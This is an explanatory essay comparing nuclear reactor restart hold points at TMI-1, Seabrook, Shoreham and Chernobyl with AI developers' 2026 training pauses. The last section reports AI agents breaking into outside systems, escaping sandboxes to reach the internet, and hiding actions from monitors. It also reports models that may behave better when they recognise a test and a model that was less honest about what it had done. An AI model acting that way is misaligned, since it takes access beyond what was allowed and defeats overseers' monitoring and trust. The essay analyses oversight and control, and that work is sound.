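The commissioners rejected the probation because they had concluded that GPU Nuclear was competent and honest enough to run the reactor. They did require a power ascension schedule with hold points, which NRC staff had to approve before restart, but they made clear that this was only because the reactor had been idle for six years.

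### The vote and the court challenge

On May 29, 1985, the commissioners voted 4–1 to lift the shutdown order (Los Angeles Times, *Panel Approves TMI-1 Restart*, 1985). The majority noted that GPU Nuclear had largely new leaders, and that 235 of the 435 managers, technical professionals and licensed operators working on unit 1 had joined the group since the accident. The training department had grown from 7 people to 55. The majority also found no persuasive evidence that anyone now in charge of the company had personally done wrong.

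Commissioner James Asselstine, who dissented, thought his colleagues had examined each incident separately and missed the pattern. The company had repeatedly denied problems, he wrote, and acted only when they threatened to delay restart further. NRC inspectors can check only a small part of what happens at a plant, so they must be able to trust what the operator reports. The staff's 1984 review gave his argument some support, concluding that the staff would probably have opposed restart earlier if they had known of Metropolitan Edison's conduct, although they now accepted GPU Nuclear.

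The majority's figures are good evidence that the company had more people and better training, but weaker evidence of candour, which was Asselstine's main concern. The commissioners did order wide-ranging appraisals after six and twelve months of operation, when there would be more to judge.

In May 1982, majorities in three nearby counties had voted against the restart in a non-binding referendum. The commissioners replied that Congress had told them to base their decision on safety, and that they had no power to act on public opinion alone.

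Opponents, including the state of Pennsylvania, went to court, and on June 7 a federal appeals court blocked the restart. They lost in the Third Circuit's *In re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* (1985), decided on August 27. The full court then voted 10–2 against rehearing the case, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation : Power Plant Restart OKd*. In *Three Mile Island Alert, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985), the Supreme Court declined on October 2 to keep the block in place. Unit 1 became critical the next day.

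### Three months to full power

The approved schedule had six NRC hold points, more than the CNSC uses for a rebuilt reactor. NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1986) gives these main stages:

| Power | Date | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | from October 3, 1985 | Low-power tests, including cooling without the main pumps |
| 40% | about October 20 | Deliberate loss of main feedwater |
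| 48% | late October to November 24 | Operator training and checks for steam generator leaks |
| 75% | November 24 to December 27 | Steady running |
| 88% | January 2, 1986 | Turbine trip |
| 100% | after January 4 | Full power |

The test at 40% power repeated the loss of main feedwater that had started the accident at unit 2. Emergency feedwater also started as required when the crew stopped the coolant pumps in early January.

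On December 27, the NRC allowed the reactor to go to full power, but deposits in the steam generators held it to 88%. The Los Angeles Times article *Restarted TMI Unit Can’t Reach 100% of Power* reported that engineers did not know when they could remove the deposits. After the planned trip on January 2 and an unplanned one on January 4, the deposits apparently cleared enough for the reactor to reach full power. The company finished within a few days of its schedule.

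In *Augmented Inspection Program for TMI-1 Restart*, Dircks (1985) planned inspection coverage around the clock for about four weeks, for 16 hours a day at 48% power, and for 12 hours a day at 75%. Inspectors spent 3,936 hours on the restart in 17 weeks, far more than ASN's inspectors spent on the start-up phase at Flamanville 3 in 2024.

The NRC gave the company its top rating in five of seven areas, including start-up testing and training, and its middle rating for plant operations and maintenance. Inspectors found seven violations, all of low severity. Some workers still behaved as if the reactor were shut down, and one group accidentally disabled an emergency feedwater pump for several hours while building scaffolding. The safety committee did thorough work, but it was sometimes unclear what the board had done with its recommendations. Managers also failed to respond effectively when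 their quality staff reported that workers were not following procedures properly.

One incident involved a routine test of the pressuriser relief valve, the part that had stuck open at unit 2. Staff ran part of the test incorrectly, wrote up the problem on two record sheets, and threw the sheets away. NRC inspectors found this, and senior managers quickly got involved in a retest. The agency called the mistake uncharacteristic and blamed poor instructions for recording test problems.

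The same reactor may restart again, under a new name. Its owner had declared it permanently closed and removed the fuel, and NRC's *Crane Clean Energy Center/Three Mile Island Unit 1 Restart Inspection Plan* now covers the restart.

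## Seabrook and Shoreham: licences limited to 5% power

The 5% limit that the Union of Concerned Scientists proposed for Three Mile Island 1 was already familiar to the NRC, which for many years had issued separate low-power licences for new plants. These let an operator load fuel, run tests and train staff at up to 5% of full power while disputes about full-power operation continued. Seabrook, in New Hampshire, and Shoreham, on Long Island, New York, both started up this way. The operators at Seabrook did not follow a stopping rule in one of the tests. Shoreham's owner ran the reactor for low-power tests, but the plant never operated commercially.

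### What the 5% licence allows

Before an American reactor can run at full power, the NRC must be satisfied with plans to protect people outside the plant in an accident. In 1982 the agency exempted low-power licences from most of this review. The NRC's *Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Loading* (1988) widened the exemption by dropping the review of systems for quickly warning the public. The agency would still check emergency planning at the plant and the operator's arrangements with outside emergency services. According to an NRC paper on the 1982 change, a full-scale emergency exercise would have to take place before the reactor exceeded 5% power.

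The NRC based its case on the small stock of fission products and the low decay heat at 5% power. If a typical reactor running at that level loses its coolant, less than 38 litres of water a minute can remove the remaining heat ten hours later. Even in an unlikely accident that could release radioactivity, the agency expected staff to have at least ten hours to act.

The proposal drew nearly 1,700 comments, about two to one in favour. Critics said dangerous amounts of some fission products can build up within 8 to 40 days at 5% power, just when the crew has least experience and the plant is most likely to contain undiscovered faults. The NRC largely accepted these points but still considered the risk low enough. Other commenters noted that the rule set no time limit, and the agency replied that the licences would cover only fuel loading, testing and training, not long-term running at 5%.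 It also admitted that Seabrook was the only plant the change was likely to affect in the near future. The exemption was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Emergency plans*.

A 5% licence allows most of the core measurements that the crew at Watts Bar 2 made before power ascension. Many need less than 1% power, and those at 3 or 4% usually take a day or two. Operators learn little from them about how the turbine runs under load, or how the core behaves when the fuel is hot and full of xenon. No measurement inside the plant can show whether people living nearby could evacuate in time, which was the main dispute at Shoreham.

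### The natural circulation test at Seabrook

New Hampshire Yankee, a division of Public Service Company of New Hampshire, received Seabrook's low-power licence on May 26, 1989, according to an NRC inspection report. On June 22 its crew ran a test that the NRC had introduced after Three Mile Island. It checked whether hot water rising from the core and cooler water sinking from the steam generators would keep the coolant moving if the main coolant pumps stopped. The crew ran the reactor at 3% power. Decay heat falls through that level in the first hour after a trip from full power, so the test could simulate a reactor that had just shut down.

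The test procedure required a manual trip if the pressuriser water level fell below 17%. The approximate times below come from the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Investigation Concerning Seabrook Low Power Testing Transient Event* (1989), an inquiry that New Hampshire's governor had requested.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:19 | The crew stops the coolant pumps to begin the test |
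| 12:26 | A valve releasing steam to the condenser sticks open |
| 12:29 | The pressuriser level reaches 17% and keeps falling |
| 12:31 | The crew closes the valve, with the level at 14.5% |
| 12:32 | An NRC inspector tells the start-up manager that the test has passed its limit |
| 12:34 | Inspectors tell the test director and the assistant operations manager |
| 12:36 | The shift supervisor orders a trip, with the level back at 21% |

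The open valve removed more heat than the reactor was producing, so the coolant cooled and contracted, lowering the level in the pressuriser. The level passed its limit, but the shift supervisor did not trip the reactor. After the crew closed the valve, the level recovered and the pressure rose. Several minutes after the level had passed its limit, the supervisor tripped the reactor at 2,310 pounds per square inch because he expected the pressure to reach the procedure's limit of 2,340.

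He had noticed the level limit. As the water fell towards 17%, he told the test director that the level was approaching "your limit" and asked an operator to report when it reached 15%.

The NRC's deputy regional administrator and two inspectors were in the control room. Yet the agency's notice that day, *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1989), attributes the trip to high pressure and does not mention the missed level limit. The NRC labelled the notice early and unverified, but anyone relying on it would have thought the crew had followed the procedure.

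### Why nobody stopped the test

The supervisor and his crew treated the 17% limit as guidance about when the test would stop producing useful data. Seabrook's normal procedures required a trip only if the level fell below 5%. The Office of the Attorney General accepted that the 17% limit had no safety purpose.

In a memo that Hodges passed on within the NRC (*Activities for the Week of 6/27/89*, 1989), the company's engineers gave a better reason for the 17% limit. When the level falls below 17%, the plant automatically closes a line that lets water out of the cooling circuit and switches off the heaters that keep up the pressure. The crew then has fewer ways to control pressure, and using the back-up spray could exceed a temperature limit in the technical specifications. The 17% limit was meant to stop the test before that could happen. But the memo is dated a week after the test, and a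 crew that does not know the reason for a limit can more easily justify ignoring it.

The start-up team knew that the trip was mandatory. The team could end the test and recommend a trip, but it had no authority to order the operating crew to trip the reactor. The start-up manager hesitated while he considered whether the supervisor had a good reason for continuing. The test director passed on the inspector's concern and accepted the supervisor's assurance that he would deal with it. In *Erratum to Reply to a Notice of Violation*, Feigenbaum (1989) told the NRC that the director had stepped back so that the licensed operators could control the plant.

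Four managers in the room had the authority to order a trip, but none of them knew about the 17% limit until an inspector told one of them. The operators had received written copies of the test the day before, and the test director had briefed them individually that morning. They had no joint briefing and no recent simulator training for the test.

There were 57 people in the control room, more than ever before, partly because other crews were watching as part of their training. The attorney general's staff thought this audience might have made the crew reluctant to stop. Some employees said they felt "on show", but others disagreed, and the investigators recognised that hindsight might have influenced the answers. Neither the NRC nor the company listed the crowd as a cause. Confusion over who was responsible for the limit is a better explanation, because it is evident in the supervisor's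 own words.

Another written check had failed before the test began. According to the company's valve evaluation, the company already knew the valve was not operational, because a request to test its movement was still open. Staff had still signed off the valves as available. Engineers later found that a misaligned actuator had made the valve bind.

### Six months before the next test

That afternoon, New Hampshire Yankee promised not to restart the reactor without the NRC's agreement. But during a 6 p.m. call, NRC officials got the impression that the company wanted to fix the valve and resume testing before it understood why the crew had ignored the limit. The attorney general's staff blamed the company for not appreciating how seriously the NRC viewed the violation, and the NRC for not clearly explaining what it expected before a restart.

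The next day, the NRC sent a confirmatory action letter recording New Hampshire Yankee's promises to review the event, correct any problems it found, and get the regional administrator's agreement before restarting. The letter did not legally prohibit further low-power operation. Testing stopped by agreement, but the company had a strong reason to keep its promises because it still needed a full-power licence.

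NRC inspectors found several violations but concluded that plant safety had not been in question. Apart from missing the trip, the operators had performed well. NRC's *Notification of Significant Enforcement Action* (1989) announced a proposed $50,000 penalty for the missed trip. At the illustrative $50 per megawatt-hour, a reactor producing 1,150 MW of electricity earns that much in less than an hour.

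The lost time could cost far more. The regional administrator did not agree to a restart until January 9, 1990, 201 days after the test, according to NRC letters. Seabrook still lacked permission for full power during that period, so the test failure did not cause all of the delay.

By then, the company had completed or begun 55 corrective actions. It had described the main ones to the NRC at a public meeting in September:

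- Operators could depart from a procedure only to protect people or prevent serious damage to equipment.
- Crews would receive joint briefings before tests and simulator training for complex ones.
- Staff would check for unfinished repairs before starting a test.
- The operations department would take responsibility for test procedures, with the start-up team giving technical support.

The last change most directly addressed the supervisor's remark about "your limit", because the people who could trip the reactor would also be responsible for the test's limits. Inspectors who watched simulator drills in December still saw minor departures from procedures but considered the crews' overall compliance acceptable.

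The company also removed its vice president of nuclear production, who had suggested restarting before it had resolved all the issues. It issued letters of reprimand in the operations department. The attorney general's staff found no evidence that the vice president had exceeded his authority under the company's rules at the time.

Opponents of the plant asked the licensing board to reopen its hearings to consider the test. The board refused, and their appeal was still pending in January 1990. So evidence from low-power operation did not automatically become part of the legal argument about full power, although NRC staff had examined it closely.

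The NRC granted a full-power licence in 1990. According to another NRC report, the agency's inspectors watched the power ascension around the clock from March 16 until May 2, and resumed this coverage on May 26, after the company had modified part of the turbine.

The supervisor had good reason to think the reactor was safe at 14.5%, and he brought it under control. But the limit was set so that everyone would know in advance when the test would end, and nobody would have to argue about it during a fault. If a crew can reinterpret a limit after reaching it, neither the regulator nor the public can predict when the next test will stop.

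### Shoreham and the cost of starting early

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) began building Shoreham in 1972 and finished about 11 years later. The original estimate was $65 million and the final cost was nearly $5.5 billion, according to *Shoreham Nuclear Plant Construction Completed*, from the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), which later took over the plant.

New York State, Suffolk County and the town of Southampton withdrew their support because they thought people around Shoreham could not evacuate safely, so LILCO had to write its own emergency plan. In late 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let a utility assume that state and local governments would cooperate in a real emergency (Los Angeles Times, *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*).

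Low-power operation had begun long before that. LILCO loaded fuel in January 1985, and the reactor first became critical on February 15, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Shoreham nuclear power plant*. The NRC issued the 5% licence that July. It cleared the plant for full power in April 1989, but on June 28 LILCO signed an agreement that led to the plant closing without ever having run above 5%. News 12's *Power of the People* describes the agreement as a deal by elected officials in response to public opposition.

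Opponents had warned that a low-power licence could make it harder to refuse the next step. Once a reactor has run, its owner can say that it works, and abandoning it costs more because parts of it are radioactive. Some evidence at the time supported this warning. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that more than 100 American plants had been cancelled since construction began at Shoreham, but that none of them had begun to test power generation. However, plants that reach testing are nearly finished, so the billions already spent on them could explain the pattern just as well.

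Shoreham weakens the argument, because New York closed the plant even though it had held a low-power licence for four years and the NRC had approved full power. Seabrook received a similar low-power licence and went on to full power. Neither outcome shows how much the first step influenced the decision, since both owners had built their plants before they asked to load fuel.

A first step can waste money even when it does not force the second. One commenter on the NRC's 1988 rule complained that Shoreham had been "irradiated unnecessarily". The agency replied that it dealt with such objections in individual licensing cases. South Shore Press' *Cautionary Tale of Long Island's Last Big Power Project*, a recollection by a reporter who had covered the dispute, says that contamination added "millions of dollars" to decommissioning costs. Even $100 million would have been less than 2% of what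 the plant cost to build.

A better comparison is between that extra cost, *C*, and the value of starting commercial operation sooner, *B*. If *p* is the chance that the plant will eventually get permission for full power, early testing is financially worthwhile when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

Suppose early testing at an 809 MW plant like Shoreham brings commercial operation forward by 60 days. At $50 per megawatt-hour, *B* is about $58 million. To justify early testing, the chance of permission needs to be above 26% if contamination adds $20 million to decommissioning, and above 63% if it adds $100 million. At Shoreham, almost four years passed between the 5% licence and clearance for full power, so LILCO could have postponed the tests for years without delaying commercial operation.

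The contamination also slowed the plant's closure. The Long Island Power Authority told the NRC that Shoreham had little radioactivity and should need a much shorter review than a plant that had operated for years at full power. It warned that maintaining the plant during the wait was very expensive. The plan was to dismantle the reactor vessel and other contaminated parts, according to the NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact*. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC OKs Plans to Dismantle Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1992) reported that the NRC approved the work in June 1992. LILCO had agreed to give up the plant almost three years earlier.

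## Chernobyl 4: a start-up test left undone

The Soviet Union put Chernobyl 4, in northern Ukraine, into service in December 1983 before anyone had successfully tested part of its emergency power supply. Staff were still trying to complete that test on April 26, 1986, when the reactor exploded. It had been running at about 6% of full power, a level at which the crews at Watts Bar 2 and Darlington were just starting to raise power.

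The best account of the causes is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), written by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group and known as INSAG-7. It corrects the group's first report, INSAG-1 (1986), and reprints a 1991 report by a commission working for the Soviet nuclear regulator.

### The missing test

If a large pipe broke and the plant lost its outside electricity, diesel generators would take over, but only after a delay. Nuclear Engineering International explains that two emergency systems could inject water immediately using compressed gas. A third relied on electric pumps, which the designers wanted the turbine generator to power as it slowed down. In the Los Angeles Times' *Turbine Tests Blamed for Nuclear Fire*, a Soviet spokesman said the experiment was meant to test whether the generator could supply the plant for 40 to 45 seconds.

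The Soviet commission thought this test should have been done before commercial operation, because the plant's safety design depended on the result. Staff had tried it at unit 3 in 1982, but the generator could not supply suitable current for long enough. Unit 4 then entered service without being tested. Chornobyl NPP's own account, *Background, chronology of the accident*, adds that other reactors of the same type, the RBMK, also started operating without the test.

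WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, says thousands of employees would have lost bonuses of up to three months' pay if officials had not signed the acceptance papers on December 31, 1983. The commission does not mention these bonuses, but it found that the Soviet system of rewards and penalties encouraged plant staff to put production before safety.

Engineers modified the equipment, and staff tried again in 1984 and 1985. Both attempts failed, according to The Chernobyl Gallery, a website about the accident. By then unit 4 was producing electricity, and a failed test no longer kept it from operating.

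### How the core changed while the test waited

At Watts Bar 2, water both cools the core and slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and the water affects the chain reaction mainly by absorbing some of them. Steam absorbs fewer, so boiling can add reactivity. The void coefficient measures this effect. When it is positive, higher power makes more steam, which adds reactivity and raises power further.

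The void coefficient depended on the age of the fuel. A new RBMK core contained about 240 extra absorbers, and each additional percentage point of steam removed about 13 pcm of reactivity. Operators took the absorbers out as the fuel was used up. Once the core reached its long-term mix of old and new fuel, the same amount of steam added 20 to 25 pcm. Losing all the water would then add 2,000 to 2,500 pcm. The IAEA gives this as four to five times the delayed neutron fraction, which is far more than enough to make the reactor prompt critical.

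By April 1986, unit 4 had only one extra absorber left, and its fuel had produced as much energy as about 600 days at full power. If the crew had done the test during power ascension, extra steam would probably have slowed the chain reaction, but two years later it sped the reaction up. The core had also built up a large stock of fission products, so even at low power it now held a lot of radioactivity that could be released.

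Before the accident, measurements at Leningrad 1 and the first two Chernobyl units had shown the void coefficient becoming strongly positive as the fuel aged, although the design documents gave a negative value for both new and long-running cores. Nobody properly analysed the discrepancy, and nobody calculated or measured the coefficient below half power.

In late 1983, Unit 4's start-up tests revealed a second flaw, in the control rods. Most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started to move down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so inserting the rods to shut down the reactor could at first increase reactivity there.

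Crews found the same effect in low-power tests at Ignalina, a new RBMK plant in Lithuania, but the plant went into service anyway. On December 23, 1983, the institute responsible for the reactor's physics warned that closer analysis would probably uncover other dangerous situations. The start-up teams proposed better rods and a limit on how many could be fully withdrawn, but neither was in place at unit 4 by the time of the accident.

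### The night of April 25–26

The crew planned to run the turbine test while shutting unit 4 down for maintenance. The IAEA gives the intended power as 700 MW of heat, while Nuclear Engineering International puts it at about 30% of full power, or roughly 960 MW.

Operators had cut the reactor to half power by the early morning of April 25. At 2 p.m. they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The regional grid controller then asked for a delay, and the reactor ran at half power for another nine hours with that system still off. Just after midnight the reactor was at 720 MW, close to the planned level, but the crew kept lowering the power. At 00:28, while an operator was switching between control systems, the power collapsed to 30 MW or less.

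Xenon was building up in the core, so operators had to withdraw more rods to raise the power again. They could get it only to about 200 MW and decided to run the test at that level. They also blocked the automatic trip for the loss of both turbines.

The operating rules required a shutdown if the rods remaining in the core were equivalent to fewer than 15 fully inserted ones. A calculation after the accident put the figure at 8. The crew probably did not know this, because the computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce it. As at Seabrook, the operators also did not know the main reason for the limit. They thought it was there to keep power evenly distributed.

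At 01:23:04 the crew cut off steam to the turbine. Over the next 36 seconds the pumps slowed and the coolant flow fell by 10 to 15%, but the commission found no readings that called for action. Then an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for a reason nobody has established. Alarms for high and rapidly rising power came on three seconds later, and within nine seconds the instruments indicated that fuel channels had burst.

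Calculations after the accident show how much the rod limit mattered. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully. With the equivalent of about 30 rods already in the core, the calculated shutdown reduced reactivity strongly from the start. With 15, the reduction over the first six seconds was small, and with 7, the shutdown added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

The commission concluded that pressing the button started the accident. The IAEA's advisers were more cautious, calling the rods' effect "probably a decisive contributory factor". The institute that had designed the reactor calculated that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel, and suggested additional causes such as a disturbance in the pumps. But in another calculation, a 20% change in the assumed starting distribution of power raised the number of badly overheated fuel assemblies from 5 to 40. The commission thought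 three or four were enough to destroy the reactor, so even the lower result supports its explanation.

### Why this reactor was less stable at low power

At 200 MW, little cool water was returning from the turbines, and the coolant entered the core only about 3°C below boiling point. A small rise in power could therefore produce a lot of new steam in the lower part of the core, where the rods were about to add reactivity as well.

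Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, disputed part of this account in Nuclear Engineering International. He denied that the high coolant flow from running all eight main pumps had brought the water closer to boiling and made the reactor unstable. The commission partly agreed. It thought the extra pumps had, if anything, hindered the runaway, and it attributed the coolant's condition mainly to the low power.

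The crew also had less information at this power level. The automatic system that used detectors inside the core worked only above 10% of full power. Below that, operators relied on detectors outside the core. These were all at mid-height, so they could not show how power was divided between the top and bottom. Just before the accident, the chain reactions in the top and bottom halves of the core were almost independent. An operator in these conditions might have to make up to 1,000 control movements an hour.

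An RBMK was much easier to control at low power during a normal start-up, when it contained no xenon. The danger on April 26 came from reaching low power by descending from a higher level, with old fuel, a lot of xenon and very few rods inserted. A programme that ranks its steps by power alone would treat both situations as the same step and would rank 200 MW as safer than 700 MW. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 MW, although nobody had done the studies to confirm it.

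After the accident, the Soviet authorities banned steady operation of RBMKs below 700 MW. This limit was a minimum, whereas those at Flamanville 3 and Darlington were all maximums. They also added absorbers to the cores, redesigned the rods, and installed a faster shutdown system that takes less than 2.5 seconds.

### How the IAEA revised the blame

In July 1986 the Soviet leadership blamed improperly supervised experiments and gross negligence, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World : Chernobyl Test Explained* reported. Soviet experts took a similar position in Vienna that August, and it became the basis of the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). They did not mention the flaw in the control rods. The 1992 report corrected several of the charges against the operators:

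| Claim in 1986 | Correction in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade continuous operation below 700 MW | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
| Operator error caused the fall to 30 MW | The cause is unknown, and the control system may have malfunctioned |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling broke the rules | The chief engineer could authorise it and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
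| The blocked turbine trip would have saved the reactor | The rules allowed the crew to block it, and the trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| The crew had too few rods in the core | This was a violation, and more dangerous than the 1986 report had recognised |

The commission also described how the same conditions could arise without any mistake by the crew. A reactor at full power could have the equivalent of 26 rods in the core, as the rules allowed, when a grid fault made it automatically reduce power to 200–300 MW. Within about an hour, xenon could bring the number of equivalent rods below 15. The rules then required the crew to shut the reactor down, which could have caused a similar accident. This is strong evidence against the Soviet claim that the accident required an extremely unlikely series of violations.

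The IAEA's advisers still considered several of the crew's actions badly judged. Their harshest criticism was that staff changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. The advisers thought the crew should have stopped and had any change properly evaluated. That criticism is fair because the crew knew the reactor was far from the condition planned for the test, even though they did not know about the rods.

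### What the regulator could have stopped

The regulator's first opportunity to intervene came in 1975, when it approved the safety report for units 3 and 4. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the safety standards and have each one authorised. The report contained no such list, although the commission later found that the design broke many of the standards. The regulator could have rejected the report as incomplete, but until 1984 it was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

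December 1983 was a better opportunity. The turbine test had not been done and the rod flaw had just come to light, so a regulator with an effective hold point before commercial service would have had two good reasons to withhold approval. It would also have needed staff who understood the problem. The IAEA notes that regulators who did receive information about earlier warnings did not fully grasp its importance.

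Plant managers treated the April 1986 turbine test as an electrical test, and the rules did not require them to get approval for it from the regulator or the reactor's designers. Hold points like those at 25% and 80% power in France would not have applied, because the reactor was coming down from full power.

Prior approval might not have prevented the accident either. The commission considered the written programme a sufficient basis for a safe test, and the crew departed from it less than an hour before the explosion. An inspector in the control room could have objected, as the NRC's inspectors did at Seabrook. But the commission believed that from about 00:30 the emergency shutdown system could no longer have stopped the reactor without damaging the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. If the commission was right, an order to trip the reactor after that time could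 have caused the accident.

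## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: training paused and resumed on their own decision

OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training twice in 2026, in the summer and again in September. Anthropic stopped part of its training for several weeks in the summer. Each company set its own conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them, and neither needed a government's permission. Both have published a fair amount about what they tested and repaired, but much less about what result would have kept training stopped.

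All three stops affected reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from scored tasks. Many of these tasks let the model use tools, for example to write and run code, so it can do harm before its release. Developers therefore keep it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and monitor it with other software for unauthorised actions.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then examined each workload separately to decide whether to resume it.

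OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On August 7 it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, classifies this capability as Critical.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research, and product work continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold so that it could first use the smaller runs to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards, and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models act as people intend.

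Low-power tests serve a similar purpose for a reactor, but they have acceptance criteria. OpenAI published no such criteria in August, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models passed easily or barely.

The security conditions were more definite. Workloads that ran untrusted code needed stronger sandboxes, and a single breach was no longer supposed to give a model internet access. The strictest rules applied to Astra and to all cybersecurity work. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research into the new environments first.

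OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. The new system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. If both steps took the full time, a model could go on acting for an hour after the detection. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's description people had to decide on it.

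OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A reactor operator loses at most a few days of output at a hold point, but OpenAI has to pay for monitoring for as long as it trains this way, so it has a lasting reason to cut back on monitoring.

### The restart on August 28

OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. OpenAI still held back some smaller experimental runs, so size was not the only factor in deciding which runs could resume. OpenAI did not say who had approved the restart, whereas the name of the official who signed each consent at Darlington is public.

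OpenAI's best published evidence of improvement came from a simulation based on the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed the tests around misconduct it already knew about. A model might also behave better because it recognises a test, and OpenAI later told its training teams to monitor for this.

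The US government played a small part. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing AI development means allowing "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether developers choose to or have to. This does not require a fixed delay. A plateau in reactor start-up testing has no fixed length either, but OpenAI alone decided how much time was enough.

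### Eleven days in September

On September 20, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and suspended internal use of them. The company says it resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. A syndicated story on NDTV dates the incident to September 2, which would make the pause 29 days long, but OpenAI's own report points to September 20, so the NDTV date may be missing a digit.

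The incident happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run. It may not have involved that run, but it revealed a gap in safeguards the company had just strengthened.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, and they reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but it does not rule out a harder route.

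The public learned of the restart on October 23, more than three weeks later. The day before, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. METR measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research studies how to control models that people cannot trust. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes.

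A second search is valuable even if the first was thorough, because the overlap helps to estimate how many flaws remain. If two teams search independently and find *a* and *b* flaws, with *m* on both lists, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{m}.$$

Suppose that OpenAI's agents found 10 flaws and outsiders found 8, of which 4 were the same. The estimated total would be 20 flaws. Together the two teams would have found 14, leaving about 6 undiscovered. If some flaws are much harder to find than others, the true number is probably higher. The two teams also need to search differently, since copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws. A reviewer who checks the repairs provides a separate safeguard, because a patch can fail or create a new problem.

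### OpenAI's case for safety cases

On September 28, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It wanted this documentation to eventually become a safety case, which it called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

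*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument about deploying a system. OpenAI would require a safety case earlier, while the model is still in training. That case would have to cover the training, the sandbox and the monitoring.

The journalist 卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team writes its case, another employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately. The team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run at once if somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the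 case.

Parts of OpenAI's guidelines are stricter than the arrangements at Watts Bar 2, where a group chaired by the test manager advised the plant manager. OpenAI assigns someone to argue against the run in a dissent report. Its rule on new problems resembles the French rule under which approval for Flamanville 3's first chain reaction could lapse. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which earns money from better models. The guidelines would give a board committee access to the safety cases, and auditors enough access to check them. OpenAI would publish its findings after investigating serious incidents.

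Also on September 28, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its instructions. The cancellation is some evidence that the company's internal reviewers can refuse a next step, but it applied only to release, and OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further training. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he did not know whether the safety case proposal would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would be "miles ahead" of existing practice.

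By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and no longer thought it responsible to train frontier models with live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. An internal advisory group may take part in these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In reactor terms, the stages are plateaus with a more formal internal review.

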